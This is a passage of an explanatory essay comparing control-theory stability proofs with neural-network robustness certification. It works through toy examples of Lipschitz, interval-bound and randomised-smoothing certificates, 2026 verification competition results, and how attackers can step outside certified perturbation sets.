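In a commentary printed with the 1985 article, Karl Johan Åström explained the same runs differently. A constant command carries too little information to determine two gains. In Rohrs's plant, the steady output equals the command whenever k₂ = 0.5 − k₁. The gains k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 1.5 satisfy this equation. So do k₁ = −18 and k₂ = 18.5, but these make the loop unstable. A constant command doesn't distinguish between the two pairs, so disturbances can push the gains along the line from one pair to the other.

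Åström's remedy was a command that varies enough to determine both gains, at a frequency low enough not to excite the unmodelled dynamics. If the engineer can't choose the command, the controller can monitor how informative it is and, when it isn't informative enough, add a test signal or stop adapting. He compared this to the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

Rohrs and colleagues trace the idea of using informative commands back at least to Brian Anderson's 1982 work. They agree that such commands help, because they make the ideal system return to equilibrium exponentially fast, and a system that does this can tolerate some modelling error. But they add that the tolerable error may be extremely small. The command that destabilised their first simulation was informative by the usual measure, but at the wrong frequency.

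Other repairs changed the rule for updating the gains. Nguyen describes two themes, limiting the gains and damping their motion. A dead band stops adaptation when the error is small. Projection stops a gain at a fixed ceiling. The σ-modification and e-modification pull the gains back as they grow. All of these methods guarantee that the error and the gains stay within bounds, but they no longer guarantee that the output will eventually follow the reference model perfectly.

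According to *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021), the bounds in an early general solution from 1988 grew so fast with uncertainty about the plant that they guaranteed only negligible robustness.

*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved a stronger result for projection. For a first-order plant, the output and the gain remain bounded for any bounded command, wherever the output starts, if the unmodelled dynamics belong to a stated class, which includes Rohrs's example. The main requirement is that the loop be stable with the gain fixed at its ceiling. For Rohrs's plant, the ceiling must therefore allow the gain of −1 that the task needs but keep the gain from reaching −17.

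That resolves the counterexample, but the new theorem assumes that an engineer knows enough about the unmodelled dynamics to put the ceiling in the right place. This requires a bound on what the designer left out, instead of the exact plant structure that the old proofs needed. A bound is much easier to measure, and it can be true of a real machine.

Nguyen's own repair adds a damping term of strength ν. When adaptation is very fast, the controller approaches fixed feedback with a gain of −2/ν. Nguyen calculates that ν must be at least 0.117 to stabilise Rohrs's plant, which is equivalent to the gain limit of −17, and he chooses 0.426 to leave a comfortable margin. The calculation uses the second factor of the plant, so the repair depends on modelling dynamics that were left unmodelled in 1985.

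In another of Nguyen's simulations, a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilises the standard adaptive controller. The repaired controller has a calculated delay margin of 0.2795 seconds, and it begins to diverge when the simulated delay reaches that value.

### Lyapunov proofs for neural network controllers

When a neural network acts as a controller, its equations are usually too complicated for anyone to guess a Lyapunov function V, so researchers now train a second network to serve as V. The trained V may satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at every sampled state but violate them at others, so training also requires a verifier to check the states that weren't sampled.

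Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, describe a system that does both. A learner trains V on sampled states. V uses ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of states into regions with flat sides, and V is a simple linear function within each. The verifier lists the regions and checks three conditions:

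1. V is zero at the equilibrium.
2. V is positive everywhere else. Since V is linear in each region, its lowest value there is at a corner, so the verifier only has to check the corners.
3. V falls along every path. In each region the slope of V is constant, and the verifier multiplies it by the exact equations of motion, splitting the region into smaller pieces until it can settle the sign.

If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, the learner adds that state to its data and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier finds no such state. In one illustration, a candidate V with eight units divides the space into 16 regions, ten of which contain violations.

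Yarbrough and colleagues prove that their tests are sound and complete. They also prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their program lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. Size is still the main obstacle in this field. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one common family of methods often gives useless bounds over large domains, and that another scales badly.

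The theorem in *Hyperlyve* assumes that the equations of motion are given and smooth, that they have a single equilibrium, and that the states of interest lie in a bounded region. It also assumes that the motion depends only on the present state. This excludes outside disturbances and delays, since a delay makes the motion depend on past states. A lag can be added to the equations as another state, but this makes verification harder.

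In the tank example, two ReLU units are enough to compute V = |x|, which falls at a rate of 2|x| when dx/dt = −2x. A verifier would correctly certify this within seconds. If the real pump and sensor each had a lag of 1.5 seconds, the certificate would still be correct for that equation, but the water level would swing more and more widely.

Checking V only on a bounded region also limits what the check can prove. The ten violations above came from a system with the equations dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, on a square where both numbers run from −10 to 10. From the state (1, 9), inside the square, x₁ climbs to about 331 before it returns to zero. Checking V only inside the square cannot prove that return, because part of the path lies outside. To guarantee that paths stay inside, researchers look for a level c such that all states with V below c lie within the verified region. A path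 that starts below c then stays below c, and so stays in the region.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses such a level for a simulated magnet that holds an iron ball in the air. An automated solver certified that V falls throughout the chosen region. In numerical checks, V also fell in a larger area than the guarantee covers, so the guarantee is conservative for the simulated model.

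Sometimes the model is deliberately simplified. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark on the stability of a small four-rotor drone moving in two dimensions. The benchmark's equations of motion are a small ReLU network trained to approximate the usual equations for the drone. This lets more verifiers handle the problem and is a fair way to compare them. But a certificate for this benchmark covers an approximation of a model of a drone, and it applies to a real drone only if the errors from both the model and the approximation are smaller than the controller's margin.

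Researchers have begun to include that loss in the theorem. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for an adaptive controller as long as the unmodelled part of the plant stays below a threshold, and treats the error of a neural network model as one such part. A larger network may reduce the error, but it can also magnify small changes more strongly, which lowers the threshold. The paper leaves open how the threshold depends on the network's design and accuracy, so an engineer who had measured the model's error could not yet tell whether it was below the threshold.

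## How perturbation analysis bounds a neural network's output

Perturbation analysis works out how much a network's output can change when its input changes. Its simplest form gives an estimate, which is accurate for very small changes and can be badly wrong for larger ones. A certificate requires a guaranteed bound, and researchers have three main ways of getting one.

A toy network is small enough to try all of them by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B. Class A scores 2·ReLU(x₁) and class B scores ReLU(x₂), where ReLU, as before, replaces negative numbers with zero. Let m be A's score minus B's:

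m = 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

At the point (0.5, 0.4), A scores 1 and B scores 0.4, so the network's answer is A, with a margin m of 0.6. The answer stays A as long as m is positive.

### Estimates from the derivative

First-order analysis replaces the network near a point with a linear approximation. At (0.5, 0.4) the derivative of m is 2 with respect to x₁ and −1 with respect to x₂. If the inputs change by d₁ and d₂, the new margin is therefore roughly

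0.6 + 2d₁ − d₂

The most harmful change of a given length lowers x₁ by twice as much as it raises x₂. The margin then falls by √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, per unit of distance, so the nearest failure is about 0.6/2.24 ≈ 0.27 away.

The condition number expresses the same sensitivity in relative terms. It is the size of the input times the steepest slope, divided by the margin. The point (0.5, 0.4) has size 0.64, so its condition number is 0.64 × 2.24 / 0.6, or about 2.4, and a 1% change in the input can change the margin by about 2.4%. At (0.5, 0.9), where the margin is only 0.1, the condition number is 23. Numerical analysts use the condition number to judge how much small errors in the data can affect a calculated answer.

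Neither number guarantees anything about a change of a fixed size. A derivative describes the limit as the change shrinks to zero, and it contains no information about how small a change has to be for the approximation to work. Suppose someone adds a third unit to the toy network:

m = 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1000·ReLU(x₁ − 0.51)

We will call this the steep network. The new unit outputs zero at (0.5, 0.4), so the margin, the derivative and the condition number don't change there. But raising x₁ by 0.011 lowers the margin to −0.38 and changes the answer to B. First-order analysis places the nearest failure about 25 times too far away and in the wrong direction.

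Derivatives are still very useful to an attacker. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, follows the slope downhill in small steps and recalculates the slope after each step.

### A limit on the slope everywhere

If the margin has a Lipschitz constant of L, its slope is never steeper than L. So if x′ is within ε of x, then

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Lε

The margin at x′ is therefore positive whenever m(x) > Lε, so a certifier only has to check that inequality. With more than two classes, it checks the winning class against each of the others. The toy network's slope never exceeds 2.24, so L = 2.24 and the certified radius is 0.27. This matches the first-order estimate, which did not guarantee that the margin stays positive within that radius.

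Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, explains that certifiers find an upper limit on L for larger networks by multiplying together the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any change, and ReLU never stretches a change, so the product limits how much the whole network can stretch one. Programs can only approximate a spectral norm. Power iteration approaches it from below and can produce a constant that is too small, which would lead to false certificates. Gram iteration is safe because it approaches the norm from above.

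The method takes little computation because a program finds L once, and each input then needs only an ordinary run of the network and a comparison. Murray's certifier takes milliseconds per input and has processed a test set of 500,000. The method assumes that every layer has a known limit, that the perturbation stays within ε in Euclidean distance, and that the network computes with exact real numbers. Running networks round their numbers, however, and Murray found certificates that were false because of this rounding.

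One reason a Lipschitz certifier can fail to certify safe inputs is that multiplying the layers' norms assumes that the change each layer stretches most comes out in the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely true. For example, moving a factor of 2 from the toy network's second layer to its first gives m = ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₂), which has the same output for every input. But the layers now have norms of 2 and 1.41, whose product is 2.83, so the certified radius drops from 0.27 to 0.21.

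The other reason is that L has to be at least as large as the network's steepest slope, however far from the input that slope occurs. The steep network has a slope of about 998 wherever x₁ is above 0.51. Even with the exact value of L, the certified radius at (0.5, 0.4) is only 0.0006, while the nearest failure is about 18 times as far away.

Some researchers avoid both problems by designing networks whose layers cannot enlarge a change in their input, which keeps L small. Hu and colleagues have scaled this approach to a billion parameters. On ImageNet, they report improving on earlier Lipschitz networks by 3% at a radius of 36/255 and by 8% at a radius of 1.

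### Ranges for every neuron

Interval bound propagation gives each input a range and works out the range of every neuron in turn. Suppose each input of the toy network can move by up to 0.15. Then x₁ is at least 0.35, so A scores at least 0.7. Since x₂ is at most 0.55, B scores at most 0.55, and the margin is at least 0.15. For a general change ε, the lower limit on the margin is

2(0.5 − ε) − (0.4 + ε) = 0.6 − 3ε

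This is positive for any ε below 0.2, so the method certifies all such changes.

The toy network's two certificates cover different sets, and neither implies the other. The Lipschitz certificate covers a disc of radius 0.27, while the interval certificate covers a square whose sides are almost 0.2 from the centre. Changing x₁ alone by 0.25 gives a point inside the disc but outside the square. The square's corners are almost 0.28 from the centre, so they lie outside the disc.

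Interval bounds cover only the neighbourhood of one input, so they reflect the fact that the steep network's extra unit stays at zero until x₁ has risen by 0.01. They certify per-coordinate changes of up to 0.0106, almost exactly the size at which the network first fails.

Interval bounds can be too loose because they ignore how quantities move together. Suppose the two inputs are pixels and the only perturbation is a change u in overall brightness, so that x₁ = 0.5 + u and x₂ = 0.4 + u, with u between −0.25 and 0.25. The true margin, 2x₁ − x₂, is 0.6 + u, which is never below 0.35. But the intervals put x₁ between 0.25 and 0.75 and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.65, which allows a margin as low as 2 × 0.25 − 0.65 = −0.15. The verifier therefore cannot certify this safe input, even though a margin of −0.15 would require one pixel to get darker while the other gets brighter, which a change in overall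 brightness cannot do.

Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the range of u and bounding the margin separately on each part. If u is between −0.25 and 0, then x₁ is at least 0.25 and x₂ is at most 0.4, so the margin is at least 2 × 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.1. If u is between 0 and 0.25, then x₁ is at least 0.5 and x₂ is at most 0.65, so the margin is at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.65 = 0.35. The two parts cover every value of u, so the margin is always positive.

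A verifier can also keep a formula for each neuron instead of a range. If it records x₁ as 0.5 + u and x₂ as 0.4 + u, it gets the exact margin, 0.6 + u, without splitting. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a framework for writing and verifying networks in the proof assistant Lean, treats ranges and formulas as two ways of evaluating the same network definition. Formulas lose accuracy at a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, because the ReLU's graph bends at zero and the verifier has to enclose it between straight lines. Branch and bound can also split here, into one case for negative inputs and one for positive inputs, and the graph is straight in each.

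Computing interval bounds alone takes little more computation than running the network twice, whereas branch and bound can take a very long time. Szász and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-complete. With 300 ReLUs that could be either active or inactive, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice the verifier never reaches most of them, because it stops splitting as soon as a bound is tight enough. If it runs out of time first, it returns "unknown", even for a safe input.

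All these methods assume that the verifier has the exact weights and can bound every operation in the network. They also need a perturbation set that someone can write as ranges or simple formulas, which is easy for brightness changes but much harder for effects like rain on a camera lens.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing doesn't need to look inside the network, only to run it. It builds a new classifier out of the old one. As *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines it, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network would choose most often if someone added random Gaussian noise to the input. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. If p is more than one half, no change smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

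R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the formula in 2019.

The bound holds because the noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of a nearby x′ come from heavily overlapping distributions, so the two votes can't be very different. The vote changes fastest when the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the path from x to x′. In that case, the winner's share at distance d falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is still above one half if d is less than R. Because the formula assumes this worst-case boundary, the radius holds in every direction, even though the samples are random.

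With σ = 0.25, the toy network classifies about 86% of noisy copies of (0.5, 0.4) as A. Φ⁻¹(0.858) is 1.07, so R is 0.25 × 1.07, or about 0.27. Smoothing loses almost nothing here because the toy network's boundary is nearly straight.

For a real network nobody knows p exactly. The certifier counts votes and calculates a lower limit on p, usually with a standard formula called the Clopper–Pearson bound. If it accepts a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high, the toy network gets these radii:

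| Noisy copies | Votes for A | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 172 | 0.770 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 858 | 0.821 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 85,800 | 0.855 | 0.26 |

Each certificate therefore comes with a confidence level, here 99.9%, instead of a proof. Someone who certifies 10,000 images this way should expect up to ten certificates to rest on a limit that is too high. The network must also run once for every noisy copy, so the bottom row takes 100,000 runs for a single input.

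Smoothing fails to certify some safe inputs because it uses too few samples. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the certified radius could not exceed 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example, however far away the nearest failure was. Adding more noise raises that limit but also makes the inputs harder to classify.

The main assumption is that the deployed system takes the vote over noisy copies of the input. A certificate for the smoothed classifier doesn't apply to the original network, and the two can give different answers. If the steep network classifies noisy copies of (0.5, 0.4), only about 38% of them get the answer A, because almost half have x₁ above 0.51. The smoothed classifier therefore answers B, while the steep network answers A for (0.5, 0.4) without noise.

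The original network must also classify noisy images accurately. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier methods on CIFAR-10, measuring changes by the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. At a radius of 0.5, one method from 2020 certifies 69.8% of images if the network was trained on noisy images and 10.2% if it was not, which is about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. Another option is to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, as the denoiser.

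*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports much higher figures, 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3.0, where the 2020 method gets only 29.2%. Its method avoids most of the sampling by passing the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. This is also first-order analysis, so such figures are guarantees only if the approximation error is bounded.

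### What verifiers can certify now

Verifiers that use bounds and branch-and-bound search compete every year on shared problems. In July 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 13 programs competed on 3,373 problems in the main track. A correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer carried a penalty of 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University had produced in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 92%.

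Some problems that used to be hard are now routine. One benchmark has 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which compute the turns aircraft should make to avoid a collision. Proofs about these networks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in that benchmark. But parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, so the values in most of the network can vary very little. On a set of traffic sign classifiers with fewer than 2 million parameters, the competitors found 36 counterexamples to 45 properties and proved none of the properties.

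Percentages like 94% depend on which problems people submit, so certified accuracy on a whole test set is more informative. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed a benchmark to the competition, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to be easy to certify. He allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. The perturbation is the most that any single number in the image can change:

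| Images and perturbation | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

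The wide network looks less robust in the first two rows, possibly only because it is harder to verify. If every image whose verification timed out were both correct and robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The 2,994 runs that timed out used about 35 days of computing in total without reaching a result.

The 66.0% in the table and the 81.7% that Hu and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 are not directly comparable. Neither result implies the other because, as with the disc and the square, each covers changes that the other doesn't. The Euclidean radius lets one number move by 36 steps if the rest stay still. The table's limit of 2/255 lets all 3,072 numbers move by two steps at once, a Euclidean distance of 0.43, which is about three times the radius.

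Transformers are harder to bound than older image networks because their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the same input and use softmax, which turns scores into proportions through exponentials and a division. Several 2026 papers, including *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), look for tighter bounds on these operations. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 image transformer problems, even though the networks had just 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and the perturbation was a single step of 1/255.

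Another program, ACT, reportedly proved all 200. However, the benchmark's organisers had removed almost every problem with a known counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. The judges marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect, and ACT settled only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems, compared with 80% for α,β-CROWN. ACT's result may be a real advance, but it would be better to wait for independent confirmation.

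Results for language models cover small models and small parts of larger systems. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies derivative-based bounds to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and tests whether the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same. At a radius of 0.002, it certifies 40% of 50 samples. The method multiplies its error allowance by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54%, but random sampling and attacks showed that some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, sampling and attacks found no false certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. That is encouraging, but the factor seems to come from these tests rather than a proof. In the steep network, doubling the first-order slope would still put the nearest failure at 0.13, when it is actually at 0.011.

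One of the competition's benchmarks uses text. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier takes a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence and tries to prove that everything in the box gets the same, correct class. The two best programs settled all 1,080 problems, and in 662 of them some point in the box got the wrong class. Each proof covers only the small network, so a new rewording that the language model places outside the box has no guarantee.

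Smoothing can be applied to larger language models because it treats them as black boxes. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to language models in general, and *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to one that detects attacks in network traffic. The detector withstood real attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points, and the paper concludes that a bound from 200 samples is conservative. This probably explains part of the gap, since using 200 samples reduced the toy network's certified radius by about a third. But the attacks came from a different model, so some of the gap may be due to weak attacks.

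## Where the comparison with adversarial perturbation breaks down

Engineers who prove that a feedback loop is stable and researchers who certify an image classifier use the same kind of argument. They fix a set of perturbations and prove that even the worst one does no harm. The small-gain condition covers every stable model error within the weight W, and the certificate for the CIFAR-10 photograph covers every image within 0.24. Neither proof depends on the source of the perturbation. In Rohrs's simulations, a disturbance at 16.1 radians per second destabilised the controller, and it would have done so whether a loose bracket or an attacker had caused it.

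Whether a perturbation comes from an accident or an attacker matters only when there is no proof of robustness. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) distinguish the mean impact of a set of perturbations from the maximum impact in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, a review of research on power grids, food webs and other systems of connected parts. Suppose 99 computers each connect only to a central one. If one of the 100 fails at random, the largest group that can still communicate shrinks by 1.98 computers on average. If an attacker disables the central one, it shrinks by 99. A proof that the maximum impact is below some limit shows that the mean is too, so it covers both accidents and attacks. Anyone who has to rely on tests instead needs different tests for accidents and attacks.

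### Random changes rarely point the wrong way

In a linear classifier, the margin is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. Let w be the list of weights, ‖w‖ its length, and θ the angle between w and a perturbation of length ε. The perturbation changes the margin by

ε‖w‖ cos θ

The worst perturbation points against w, so the cosine of the angle θ between them is −1. In d dimensions, the squared cosines of the angles between a perturbation and any d perpendicular directions add up to 1. A random perturbation favours none of these directions, so each squared cosine averages 1/d, and cos θ is typically about 1/√d in size. A random perturbation therefore typically moves the margin about 1/√d as far as the worst one of the same length.

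| Input | Numbers in the input (d) | √d |
|---|---|---|
| The toy network's | 2 | 1.4 |
| A handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels | 784 | 28 |
| A CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 55 |
| A colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 |

Control engineers often have only a few unknown numbers, such as two lags and a delay. If the margin responds linearly to three such numbers, 50 random changes of a given size have a 92% chance of including one that does at least 90% of the worst possible damage for that size. For the 224-by-224 image, the most harmful of 50 random changes typically does about 0.6% of the worst possible damage.

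*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived the √d factor for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to classifiers whose boundaries between classes are nearly flat. They also considered an attacker who finds the worst perturbation within m randomly chosen directions. The factor falls to √(d/m), so an attacker with 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the worst one overall. On four image classifiers, the average measured ratio was within 10% of √(d/m). *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extended the theory to other kinds of noise.

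Fawzi and colleagues presented the √d factor as good news because a classifier can withstand random noise even when the nearest failure is very close. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued conversely that if noise causes any errors, there must be failures nearby. Suppose a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image wrong when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Its nearest failure is then 0.23 from the original, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. If noise caused only one error in a million, the nearest failure would still be only 0.48 away, and a tester could run thousands of noisy copies without seeing an error.

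Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks roughly followed the linear formula, and they concluded that adversarial examples and errors in noise are two signs of the same weakness. But the formula's prediction can be far off. In one of their examples, a photograph of a panda, the rate at which noise made the network answer "miniature poodle" implied an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting that answer found one at 0.189, but an attack allowing any wrong answer found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

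In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only perturbed images that the task could have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%, so most of the attacker's advantage in this task came from images outside that set.

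*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares random testing with adversarial attacks. The researchers trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and for a typical pair their attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. When the random perturbations could be up to twice as long as the successful attack, 0.17% of the images changed class at least once. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For two ImageNet networks, attacks succeeded on 94% and 97% of images, but random perturbations up to ten times longer changed the answer for 2.5% and 1.4% of those images.

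Small as they are, these figures are much higher than theory predicts. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat, a random perturbation up to ten times as long as the distance to it crosses it with a probability of at most

½(1 − 1/100)^(d/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, this probability is about one in ten million per attempt, so 2,000 attempts should change the answer for at most 0.02% of images. The observed figure was 41%. Either the real boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack did not find the nearest failures. The second explanation would be enough if the attack's perturbations were about 1.6 times longer than necessary. The theorem is correct, but at least one of its assumptions does not hold for these networks or for how the researchers measured the distance.

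High-dimensional geometry doesn't explain why real networks fail on images so close to ordinary ones. Some theorems show that such failures are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class is spread smoothly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption by reducing the same photographs to several sizes. Real classes occupied very small regions, which shrank exponentially as resolution rose, so the assumption looks false. Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. Forcing the network to give one particular wrong answer took only a slightly larger perturbation than causing any error, and the difference narrowed as the images grew. The researchers did not determine whether the cause is the data or the design of the networks.

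*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that, among a set of ImageNet models, the ones that resisted attacks better assigned each class a region with fewer dimensions. This correlation across a modest number of models doesn't show that shrinking the regions would make a model robust.

Random noise is also a poor model of natural changes to images. Ford and colleagues tested a network on ImageNet photographs with heavy noise, and it got 57% right. It got only 10% right on the versions published by the benchmark's creators, which differed mainly in having been JPEG-compressed. The compression wasn't an attack, but it changes pixels in patterns, just as a change in lighting shifts them all together, and such a pattern may happen to be one that causes errors. Training against attacks doesn't necessarily help with these patterns either. It reduced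 another network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with severe contrast changes from 85.7% to 55.3%.

A tester who is worried about naturally occurring disturbances should therefore sample real ones, such as those caused by compression software or weather. The tester can then estimate how often those disturbances will cause failures, which is usually what the operator wants to know.

A tester who is worried about attackers has to search for failures, preferably with help from someone good at finding them. A successful search proves that a failure exists and that the nearest one is no farther away than the one found. If the search finds nothing, there is still no upper limit on how many inputs can fail, because a better search may succeed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that three re-examinations found a total of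 18 published defences to be weaker than their inventors had reported. If a defence seems to do better against an attacker who can see inside the network than against one who can't, the search was incomplete, since the better-informed attacker could copy the other one.

### Attackers can leave the perturbation set

Physics limits natural disturbances. A pump's lag depends on its motor and its pipes, so an engineer who has measured fifty pumps of the same model can reasonably expect the next one to be similar. The engineer can then choose W from the measurements and add a margin for error.

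Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defences against an attacker who is given a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real situation in which the attacker would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none. For example, people who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind, and spammers can compose an image from scratch.

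Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. When they changed only the background and left the digit easy to read, the classifier failed on every image. They also tried drawing a line across the digit at a random angle. This attack required no knowledge of the network, and it took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake.

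A certified classifier can mislabel an altered image while its certificates remain correct. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that makes large but smooth changes to an image and avoids strong shifts in colour, so that the picture still looks natural. The attack also searches for an altered image whose neighbours all get the same wrong label. In one example, a natural photograph had a certified radius of 0.13, while an altered version that the classifier got wrong had a radius of 0.24. On CIFAR-10, with one common level of smoothing noise, the average radius was 0.47 for natural images and 0.65 for altered ones. On ImageNet, however, the altered images had smaller radii than the natural ones at two of the three noise levels, though the attack tried only ten of the possible wrong classes for each image.

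Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks whose certificates come from interval bounds. For nine small CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation of 8/255, an average of 28% of natural images were correctly classified and certified. After the attack, 33% of images were misclassified and certified. Someone who trusted certified answers would have trusted more answers under attack than in normal use.

Testing against natural disturbances therefore includes measuring them to find out whether they stay inside the perturbation set. Testers who play the attacker should be free to go outside that set and make any change that would serve a real attacker's purpose, including large, easily visible ones.

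### Why a larger perturbation set is not enough

Making the set large enough to include these attacks can also bring in images that look very different, because distance in pixels is a poor guide to what people see. For example, if an image is a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, moving the pattern sideways by one pixel reverses the color of every pixel. A person would hardly notice, yet at CIFAR-10 size the distance is about 55, the largest possible between two images. A ball of that radius around the checkerboard contains every possible image, so a classifier certified over the whole ball would have to give every image the same answer.

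Photographs have the same problem to a lesser degree. Gilmer and colleagues note that some images at a given distance from an original look almost identical to it, while others at the same distance are plainly different. They changed the backgrounds of digits so much that a ball large enough to include those changes would also have included other digits. Tramèr and colleagues studied a digit classifier whose guarantee already covered a ball that included other digits, so it provably kept its old answer after the digit had changed. Enlarging the ball would make such a guarantee worse.

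A larger set also reduces performance. In the CIFAR-10 verification runs described earlier, enlarging the set from 2/255 to 8/255 nearly halved the share of images that the standard networks classified correctly with a certificate, and the networks classified fewer unaltered images correctly. Engineers face a similar trade-off between tolerating lag and correcting errors quickly.

A better version of the reply is to reshape the set to include specific kinds of change, such as shifts, rotations and different lighting. This works well for natural disturbances that someone can describe and measure. As the brightness example showed, a verifier can cover a whole range of lighting without covering every other change of the same size. The approach works less well against attackers, because they can look at the list of included changes and pick something else. Adding the two attacks on digits would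 stop those two, but an attacker could then draw a circle instead of a line.

Gilmer and colleagues disagree in their paper about which perturbation sets are worth studying. Most of its argument is that small distances have little to do with security. An attacker can submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes about 20 attempts on average if the error rate is 5%. A defence that raises the error rate on ordinary images makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissents in a separate section. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He would choose a defence by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

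Goodfellow's proposal is sensible for choosing between models, but it requires an estimate of how often and by what method people will attack, which is hard to know. He also defends research on small perturbations as basic science that may help with security later. That seems a fair description of most of the certified accuracies reported in 2026, which still concern balls of small perturbations. Although they are a good measure of progress on a difficult mathematical problem, they are a poor estimate of how a classifier would fare against someone trying to make it fail.

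### Attackers read the analysis

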